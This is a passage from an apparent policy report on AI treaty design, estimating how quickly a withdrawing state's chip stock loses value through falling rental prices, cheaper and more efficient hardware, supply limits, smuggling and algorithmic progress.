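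Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, accepts the logic of Nvidia's reply but doubts that the market works this way. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), he argues that too few companies want used chips to absorb Nvidia's data-centre sales of more than $115 billion a year. Most businesses rent AI services instead of buying hardware, and a buyer of used chips also needs a building with enough power and cooling. New generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and push down the price of everything older. As evidence he cites the rental price of an H100, which had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10. He expects old chips to sell, but not at prices that would justify a five- or six-year schedule.

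Kshirsagar also says that rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin, which is doubtful if running costs mean mainly electricity. Figures from Léobet and colleagues imply that each hour of H100 use at Jean Zay takes about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, including cooling and storage. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs nine cents, about 4% of a $2.10 hourly rent. The rent also has to cover staff, networking and the building, but it could fall much further before an H100 was no longer worth running.

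His argument about limited power is stronger. If a data centre cannot get more electricity, it can earn more by using its supply for newer chips, which do more work per watt. It may then retire an H100 that still covers its own costs. But this only applies to an owner who can buy newer chips. A departing state under an embargo could not replace the old chip, so retiring it would only leave the rack empty.

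Neither side in this dispute is trying to measure how long a chip can help a state train or run a dangerous model. A treaty that based its survival period on the six years used in company accounts would repeat the mistake of copying the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty years, because both figures were chosen for other purposes.

### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

Rental prices are a better guide to a chip's economic life than accounting schedules, because they show what someone will pay to use the chip now. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, publishes a history of H100 rental prices alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. For one-year contracts, the history gives the range of the middle half of prices reported by buyers and sellers.

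| Period | One-year H100 contract, dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

Between early 2023 and October 2025, the midpoint fell 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. By April 2026, the last month in the price history, it had risen back to $2.40, slightly above its level two years earlier. The fall is smaller than the 70% that Kshirsagar gives, probably because his $8 peak is for chips rented by the hour without a contract. That part of the market is more volatile, and most rental business is done under contracts of six months or more.

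H100 rents rose as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became available, although most observers had expected them to keep falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains the rise. Demand grew quickly for AI agents that write software, for image and video generation, and for models with freely available weights. Memory prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised prices by even more. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which left customers competing for existing ones. By March 2026, it was almost impossible to find H100s to rent on a contract of any length. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some contracts now run through 2028.

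SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in this market. Its direct contact with buyers and sellers also lets it see unpublished contract prices. If its figures are right, the trend in rents that Kshirsagar used as evidence in December had reversed within three months. The reversal would mean that a chip's economic life depends on how easily people can get newer ones, and SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents lengthen that life. The reversal would not prove that six-year schedules are correct, since shortages end.

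A treaty that restricted chip production would create a shortage, so old chips could keep earning for longer. China's current shortage may show what to expect. Analysts quoted by Fortune call its demand for AI chips "insatiable", because its own supply is several generations behind the US supply and several times smaller. They expect a black market to fill part of the gap. They add that inference often doesn't require the latest hardware, since a larger number of older chips can do the same work.

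### The DumpsterCluster

Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether V100s that data centres had thrown out could still run modern language models. A 16-gigabyte V100 cost $10,000 at launch in May 2018 and about $60 second-hand in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The 40-gigabyte A100, launched two years later at $12,000, had fallen 84.2% to $1,900 by then.

To describe the decline, they fitted the curve

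P(t) = P0·exp(−(t/τ)^β)

where P0 is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, τ sets the timescale and β sets the shape. If β is 1, the price falls by the same percentage every year. They found a β of 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, which means that the percentage loss grows as the chip ages. On these curves the V100 lost half its price after about three and a half years and the A100 after almost five. The curves fit almost perfectly, but they rest on a few eBay prices, none from the first three years.

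Prices in those early years do not always fall. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that second-hand H100s sold for up to $50,000 when supplies were shortest in mid-2024, above the retail price of $25,000–40,000, and then dropped sharply. The 2026 shortage did little to support V100 prices. Cao and colleagues paid about $200 for each of their V100s in mid-2024 and could have bought them for less than a third of that in March 2026, while H100 rents were climbing. Scarcity seems to raise the price of chips that buyers can easily use, and so far the V100 has not been one of them.

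They bought everything else second-hand too, including the motherboards and network cards. The cluster cost about $32,000 to build in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. They used it to run language models for a year.

The main technical difficulty was that a V100 has little memory and exchanges data slowly with other chips. The usual method splits each layer of a model across several chips, which must then combine their results at every layer. Cao and colleagues instead gave each chip one or more whole layers. A chip finishes its part, passes the result to the next chip and starts on the next piece of work. Ordinary processors handle the transfers in the background so the GPUs can keep calculating.

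The team then measured performance with two versions of Meta's Llama model. Speed is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. These are the results for the version with 70 billion weights, with running costs at Chinese electricity prices. (The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.)

| Llama 70B | 128 V100s | 8 H100s | 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $7,680 | $148,000 | $600,000 |
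| Tokens per second | 1,512 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| Running cost per million tokens | $0.07 | $0.0022 | $0.0017 |
| Total cost per million tokens over three years | $0.12 | $0.08 | $0.17 |

(The B200 price is for a complete system and the others are for second-hand GPUs alone.)

The V100s ran at about a thirteenth of the speed of eight H100s, at around 30 times the running cost. They emitted about 41 times as much carbon per token as the B200s. But the chips were so cheap that their total cost over three years was only one and a half times that of the H100s, and lower than that of the B200s. At American electricity prices the V100s were the most expensive of the three, at $0.26 per million tokens, but that is still well below the $0.88 that one company charged customers for running a model of this size. These figures leave out staff, so they understate the cost of the V100s in particular, because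 that cluster needs so much attention. Still, someone with cheap power and the right skills can apparently make a profit from a chip that has lost 99.4% of its price, and a government might not care whether it made one.

With the smaller version of Llama, which has 8 billion weights, the 128 V100s were faster than a single B200 on work with long inputs, processing 224,000 tokens a second compared with 63,000. They were slower on a sample of real conversations, processing 21,500 tokens a second compared with the B200's 44,000.

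Both headline speeds for the full cluster are exact multiples of the speeds for smaller groups of V100s, 32 times a group of four for the small model and eight times a group of 16 for the large one. The cluster therefore seems to act as many small machines, each with its own copy of the model. That works for inference, where users' requests are independent of each other. Cao and colleagues did not try training a large model, which would require all 128 chips to exchange results continually. Their experiment is good evidence that a departing state could keep using a saved model on very old chips, but much weaker evidence that it could train a new one.

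It also shows how hard it would be to set a limit on old chips. A V100's maximum speed is slightly over an eighth of an H100's, so 128 V100s would be slightly faster in total than the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unmonitored. Yet this $22,000 cluster of discarded parts does only about 4% of the work of 16 H100s on the 70-billion-weight model, and nearly half on the smaller model with long inputs.

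## How fast newer hardware overtakes an old stock

A departing state's chips would lose value the way the V100s in the DumpsterCluster did, as long as chip makers keep releasing better ones and rivals keep buying them.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers 24 chips from six companies, sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold in large numbers therefore count for more than scarce chips that offered better value.

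Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic gets the same score for both, so chip makers do not raise their score just by using shorter numbers.

Earlier data series based on 32-bit precision showed slower growth because they left out much of what makes new chips good at AI. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and chip makers have added tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for the matrix multiplication that AI models rely on. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year and that 32-bit speed followed a similar trend. Tensor cores and new number formats brought further gains. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI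 chips* (2026) estimates that machine learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015.

The same overview estimates that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, which is below the newer estimate's interval. The newer series is short, and its growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A state that left just before such a switch would see newer chips overtake its own much sooner than a state that left just after one. But a longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, from 2016, which is also 49% a year.

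At this rate it is easy to calculate the replacement cost of a stock, meaning the price of buying the same performance new. If the stock would cost P0 at exit, then after t years it would cost

P(t) = P0/1.49^t

At a factor of 1.49 per year, the cost of a given level of performance halves in ln 2/ln 1.49 = 0.693/0.399, or about 1.7 years. The ends of the interval give halving times of 2.3 and 1.4 years. Performance that cost $100 million at exit would cost about $45 million after two years and $14 million after five.

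Old chips can sell for even less than the price of the same performance in new hardware. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the performance of a V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 would have cost about $450 to buy new in March 2026, yet second-hand V100s were selling for about $60. V100s have small memory and slow connections, and they use far more electricity than newer chips for each unit of work.

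### The electricity bill

Leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their efficiency every two years (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). Epoch AI's 2026 overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. The overview's example is closer to the lower rate. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the 2020 A100, a gain of 32% a year. At these rates, a five-year-old chip needs 3.6 to 5.4 times as much electricity as a new one to do the same work.

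That ratio matters to a cloud company, because competitors running newer chips can undercut it, but it may matter much less to a government. At the rate of use measured at Jean Zay, 10,000 H100s would use about $8 million of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips cost around $260 million at 2025 prices. Five years later, new chips could do the same work with roughly $2 million of electricity a year. Keeping the old ones would therefore waste about $6 million a year, which a state that had left a security treaty to keep its AI programme would probably pay.

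A state could run short of power before it ran short of money. A million H100s would draw around 900 megawatts, the output of a large power station, and a state without that much to spare could run only some of its chips. Old hardware would then lose absolute value as well, although the state could still cut off other electricity users.

### Better chips, cheaper compute and a growing total

People often treat three growth rates as interchangeable when they describe how fast AI hardware advances.

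| | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Performance of one leading chip | 1.6 times, since 2015 | 1.5 years |
| Cheaper compute | Performance per dollar | 1.49 times, since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Growing total | All AI computing power in the world | 3 times, in 2025 | 7–8 months |

Better chips reduce the number of machines a country needs to buy, house or hide. Cheaper compute lowers the cost for a departing state to replace its stock. How fast its existing stock shrinks as a share of the world's depends only on how fast the world total grows. That total grows much faster than chips improve or compute gets cheaper, because buyers also spend more every year. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $16 billion at the end of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025.

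In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on incomplete sales data for the last quarter of 2025. Later data for that quarter raise the total to roughly 20 million. The total tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. These figures count chips that manufacturers have delivered, some of which are not yet running, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips.

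Total computing power may not keep tripling every year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

Suppose a departing state held 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1% of the world's total. The earlier formula for relative share gives a half-life of ln 2/(δ + g). If 4% of the state's chips fail each year and the world's total grows 2.5 times a year (so g = ln 2.5, or 0.92), its share halves in just under nine months. The share falls to 0.15% after two years and to less than 0.01% after five. Chip failures contribute almost nothing to this decline. Other growth estimates give similar results. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*,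 which models supply-chain limits, projects growth of 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027, which gives a half-life of about ten months.

Chinese companies held about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures relayed by Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Their stock grew almost fivefold in two years, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that their share of the world's total fell to just over 5%. These figures do not seem to include smuggled chips. A state that left the treaty and could not add to its stock would fall behind much faster.

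A tiny share of the world's computing power can still be enough to train an advanced model. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from the V100 onward, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The developers of these models could buy newer chips but still found the older ones good enough for their most ambitious work. If a state left the treaty with newly released chips, a two-year survival period would probably end while companies elsewhere were still training frontier models on the same chip design.

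### If new chips stop coming

All these rates come from a market in which chip makers sell as much as they can produce. An AI agreement might deliberately end that, which would lower g. This table shows the half-life of the departing state's share if 4% of its chips fail each year.

| Rivals' working stock | Half-life of the departing state's share |
|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 9 months |
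| Grows 50% a year | 19 months |
| Grows 10% a year | 5 years |
| Stays level, because rivals replace failed chips | 17 years |
| Shrinks 4% a year, because nobody makes chips | No decline |

Relative decay slows towards the failure rate as limits on production tighten. A complete ban on production would stop this decay, because the rivals' chips would fail as fast as the departing state's. A treaty that closed the chip factories would therefore leave its members unable to outgrow a state that left.

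Limits would also affect the replacement cost. Performance per dollar improves mainly because each new generation of chips is better than the last. If no new generation arrived, the cost would stop halving every 1.7 years. A shortage could even raise it, as happened with H100 rental prices in early 2026.

An agreement could instead let production continue but track every new chip into a monitored data centre. The members' total would keep growing, so the departing state's share would shrink as fast as before. But members could not use their monitored chips for prohibited training, while the departing state could use all of its own. Unless the members were ready to abandon the limits themselves, the state's share of the world's chips would greatly understate its position in a race to build a prohibited system.

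### Replacing the stock

If a departing state can buy chips freely, it can replace a restricted stock quickly. Epoch AI's data imply that chip companies sold more than four million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so the 200,000 in the example amount to less than five days of sales. Putting the new chips to work would take longer. Finke's figures for the fastest data centres suggest a wait of four to 12 months, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a gigawatt-scale site usually takes about two years. A clause that restricted only the old chips would lose most of its purpose within one or two years of exit.

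A state under an embargo would face a concentrated supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips for designers such as Nvidia and Google. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If the countries where these companies operate stayed in the treaty, they could cut off a departing state's supply at several points. If one of those countries left, it could withhold its own part of the supply chain from everyone else.

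High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory to processor) would be harder to replace than the processors themselves. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing, according to Epoch AI. A state with its own factories for phone or computer processors could switch them to AI chips, but it would still need the memory and packaging, which have little spare capacity anywhere.

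Building new factories takes years even with every supplier's help. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An embargoed state would lack ASML's newest machines and might have to develop substitutes before it could start.

China has been trying to replace foreign chips since October 2022, when the United States broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 Huawei's Ascend chips were adding about 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, though its estimates are rougher for Huawei than for Nvidia. At that pace, a state could replace 200,000 H100-equivalents in four to five months and a million in just under two years.

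Those times are probably too short for most countries, because China already had a large chip industry and could still buy some foreign chips and equipment. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explained in 2025 that China's domestic chips were also less useful than the totals suggest, because they were spread among many developers and often defective. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is still about 105,000 H100-equivalents, far too many to ignore under a treaty limiting training to 10^24 FLOP.

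Smuggling would also shorten replacement time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A treaty that tracked every chip from the factory would make smuggling harder, and a limit on production would leave fewer chips to smuggle. But if smugglers could still deliver 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly the average since 2022 under the median estimate, they could replace the stock in the example within a year.

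Where an embargo holds, the old chips become the departing state's scarcest asset, so restricting them limits its whole programme. How long the restriction remains worthwhile depends on whether the remaining members keep adding chips they are free to use. If they do not, a survival period based on today's pace of hardware progress would end far too early.

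## How algorithmic progress changes what old chips can do

Better methods let a departing state do more with the chips it already has, even as better hardware elsewhere lowers their relative value. The rate of improvement depends on a, the factor by which the methods available to the state improve each year. If between 1% and 9% of its chips fail each year, its effective compute still grows as long as a is above about 1.09. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of roughly 1.09 to a factor of 60 a year.

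### Estimates from past models

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If reaching that capability takes 10^25 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^24 the next, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold. The measure includes gains from anything that saves compute, including better training data.

The first measurements came from image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite.

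For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and eight co-authors. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. Both estimates describe past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage that has produced much of the progress since 2023.

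Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. Most tests stop being informative within a year or two because the best models score close to full marks, so they first combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability for 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k·ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods used. The constant k is how much capability rises with compute alone. To estimate it, they needed groups of models that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

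That result depends heavily on the 12 Llama models. With a smaller k, compute explains less of the improvement and methods explain more. The two older Llama groups imply a rate of four- or fivefold a year, and the newest implies twentyfold. The full range is from one, which would mean methods did not improve at all, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, estimates progress without the statistical model. For each level of capability, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average using Scher's subjective weights was about 60-fold. Scher expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

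Each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that one capability level gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year. He also points to GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken as a trend, that is a gain of 240 million times a year. More likely, one company was less efficient than the other. A median is less sensitive to such cases than an average, so the median of 16 is a safer reading of Scher's data than the average of 60.

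Running a finished model has also become more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices and looking only at open models, to remove the effect of competition between sellers, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. This kind of progress would help a departing state even if it never trained a model, provided it could get the newer ones.

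None of the training estimates comes from a controlled experiment. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and compute and methods have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho concedes that his 2024 paper wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this error could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

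### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. They allowed another factor of less than ten for innovations they knew only from other papers. Even if both gains were a full tenfold, a factor of more than 200 would remain unexplained.

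Most of the missing gains seem to depend on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it began to replace in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the gap keeps widening in the same way, it reaches 352 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more data, published in 2022, multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. With smaller innovations included, they can account for a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the 2022 rule make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

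This matters a great deal to a state whose compute is frozen. If a developer switches to the Transformer and then increases its budget every year, its advantage over the LSTM also grows every year. The usual method counts this growth as steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody has invented anything since the switch. A developer with a fixed budget gets the advantage only once, then makes no progress until someone finds another innovation. The gains that do not depend on scale total only 2.6-fold over the whole period, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts to about 9% a year. At that rate, better methods would only just offset the highest measured rate of chip failure.

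That understates what a large old cluster could gain. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so the conclusion that small developers gain less applies to budgets far below that of a departing state with 10,000 H100s, which could use 10^24 FLOP in three days. Such a state would already get the full benefit of the Transformer and would get the full benefit of the next large innovation at once, so its progress would probably come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues also did not run experiments on training data, which may account for most of the gains at a fixed scale.

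Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much compute newer text and newer recipes save in training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a language model and one public body of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The newest text and recipe together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, which is less than the product of the two factors.

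Their setup resembles the position of a departing state quite closely, because the compute is fixed and everything else is public. But the runs were very small, and the result could change in either direction at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest that large models benefit less from carefully chosen text, since they have room to absorb poor text too. But some newer designs only help in large models. The experiment also left out post-training.

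Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, comes to a similar view by sorting innovations into types. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or by about 30% a year. He attributes much of the rest to better data and to engineering for particular hardware, whose gains are eventually exhausted. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and some readers who know the field better objected that he had left out dozens of published techniques. He revised his estimate upwards in response.

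Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, so the price fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the fall could combine a factor of six from cheaper hardware, five from better algorithms, two and a half from engineering and eight from better data. A state confined to its old chips would not benefit from cheaper hardware, but the other three factors would still cut the cost 100-fold over the seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is a guess, but cheaper hardware cannot plausibly explain most of a 600-fold fall.

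In his essay, Ho accepts much of this criticism. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe of two models with such similar designs, unless better data and growing scale account for much of the difference. But he also points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results across five orders of magnitude, and that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data might explain that improvement, but scale cannot. His best guess, including post-training, is still about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next.

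The essay also compares two models trained at a much larger scale than those in the experiments. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates that this represents two- to fivefold progress a year. OpenAI had much stronger models by 2025 and could have used them to produce training data, so a state without such models might not do as well.

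Some evidence suggests that progress at fixed compute is slower. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores developers can reach after post-training, for a given amount of pretraining compute. This ceiling was fairly stable over time on four of the six tasks studied, so an old cluster would have gained little on those tasks.

To compare the estimates, suppose a prohibited system takes 10^25 FLOP to train on the day a state leaves, ten times the draft treaty's limit. The last column gives the time until the state could train the system within the limit.

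| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | 26 years |
| Public recipes and data at a small fixed budget, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 5 years |
| Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times | 3 years |
| Statistical estimate from 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 2 years and 4 months |
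| Single scale of capability, central estimate | 6 times | 15 months |
| Ho's overall guess, including post-training | 10 times | 1 year |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025, median | 16 times | 10 months |

Under the first four estimates, a two-year survival period would end before the state could do this, and under the last three it would end afterwards. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

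### Catching up with a known capability

Scher's 16-fold rate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up progress is usually faster because the first developer to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary, and later developers know the capability is possible and can learn from the leader's model.

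In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Accounts of training compute normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. But it does not by itself let developers surpass the larger model.

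In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that differences in training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where the training compute of the top model grew by a factor of almost 5,000. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by a factor of 50.

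The rate that applies to a departing state therefore depends on what others have already built. If companies elsewhere keep advancing and release their models, the state can follow them, and its old chips become more useful at roughly the catch-up rate. For example, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute that the draft treaty allows. If the compute needed to match it fell 2.7-fold a year, a developer could do so within the limit about 17 months after its release. If it fell 16-fold a year, a developer could do so after six months.

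If the remaining parties keep their limits, the state can catch up only with the best models available when it left. To go further, it would have to develop new capabilities without a better model to imitate. Compute has mattered most for this kind of work, and the state's compute is frozen. Since nobody has yet built a superintelligence, catch-up rates probably overstate how soon an old cluster could produce one while the treaty held elsewhere. They are a better guide to when the cluster could reproduce dangerous capabilities that already exist.

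### Do better methods reach old chips?

The argument that an old chip stock becomes more dangerous over time depends on four assumptions: methods keep improving, the improvements reach the departing state, they work on the chips it has, and no restriction stops the state from using them. Each chip would then do more every year, so a limit fixed in FLOP would allow increasingly capable systems. The evidence that methods have improved is strong, though the rate is uncertain. The other three assumptions are more open to doubt.

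Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, but a state that could use only public methods would probably still have got a good part of the gain. Mertens and colleagues separate techniques shared across the field from those that belong to one developer, and find that the two contributed about equally to the fiftyfold fall. Shared techniques gave a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year. The separation is imperfect, since what looks like a company's own technique may also be better data or a better model to copy from. DeepSeek and the Chinese company behind Kimi K2 have published detailed accounts of how they train large models. A state that lost access to new publications would have to rely on its own researchers, and the most efficient developers in the study got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small ones did.

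Some engineering gains depend on chip features that older hardware may lack. Byrnes notes that developers can use numbers with fewer bits only if the chip handles them efficiently, and a commenter on his post adds that a GPU from 2018 is of little use for running models in 8-bit form. Another commenter says that FlashAttention, a technique for speeding up Transformers, helps less on older chips. A state holding V100s would miss these gains, and one holding H100s would begin to miss them as developers wrote software for later generations.

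Better data, by contrast, consists of text files that anyone can download and use with any chip. It was the larger of the two sources of progress in Patel and Han's experiment. Many changes to a model's design also carry over to older chips. Old hardware therefore probably slows the gains without stopping them.

A treaty could try to prevent algorithmic gains by restricting research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may not let inspectors into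 classified programmes. These measures would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Those researchers could move to a departing state. Unless the survival clause also covered research, the state would be free to employ them from the day its withdrawal took effect, and the members' restrictions would then mainly limit what it could copy. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A state keeps the methods it already knows even if members stop publishing new ones.

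Limits on compute may slow research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the largest gains appear only at large scale, developers who cannot run large experiments will struggle to discover them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because their budgets kept growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A state under embargo would have strong reason to look for such methods. No country has yet faced such a limit for long enough to test either prediction.

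### A limit that has to fall

Barnett points out that members of a treaty limiting training compute have to lower the limit once rising efficiency lets developers train a dangerous model within it, and that as the compute needed falls further, clusters too small for anyone to monitor become sufficient. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable at some point if progress continued unchecked, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

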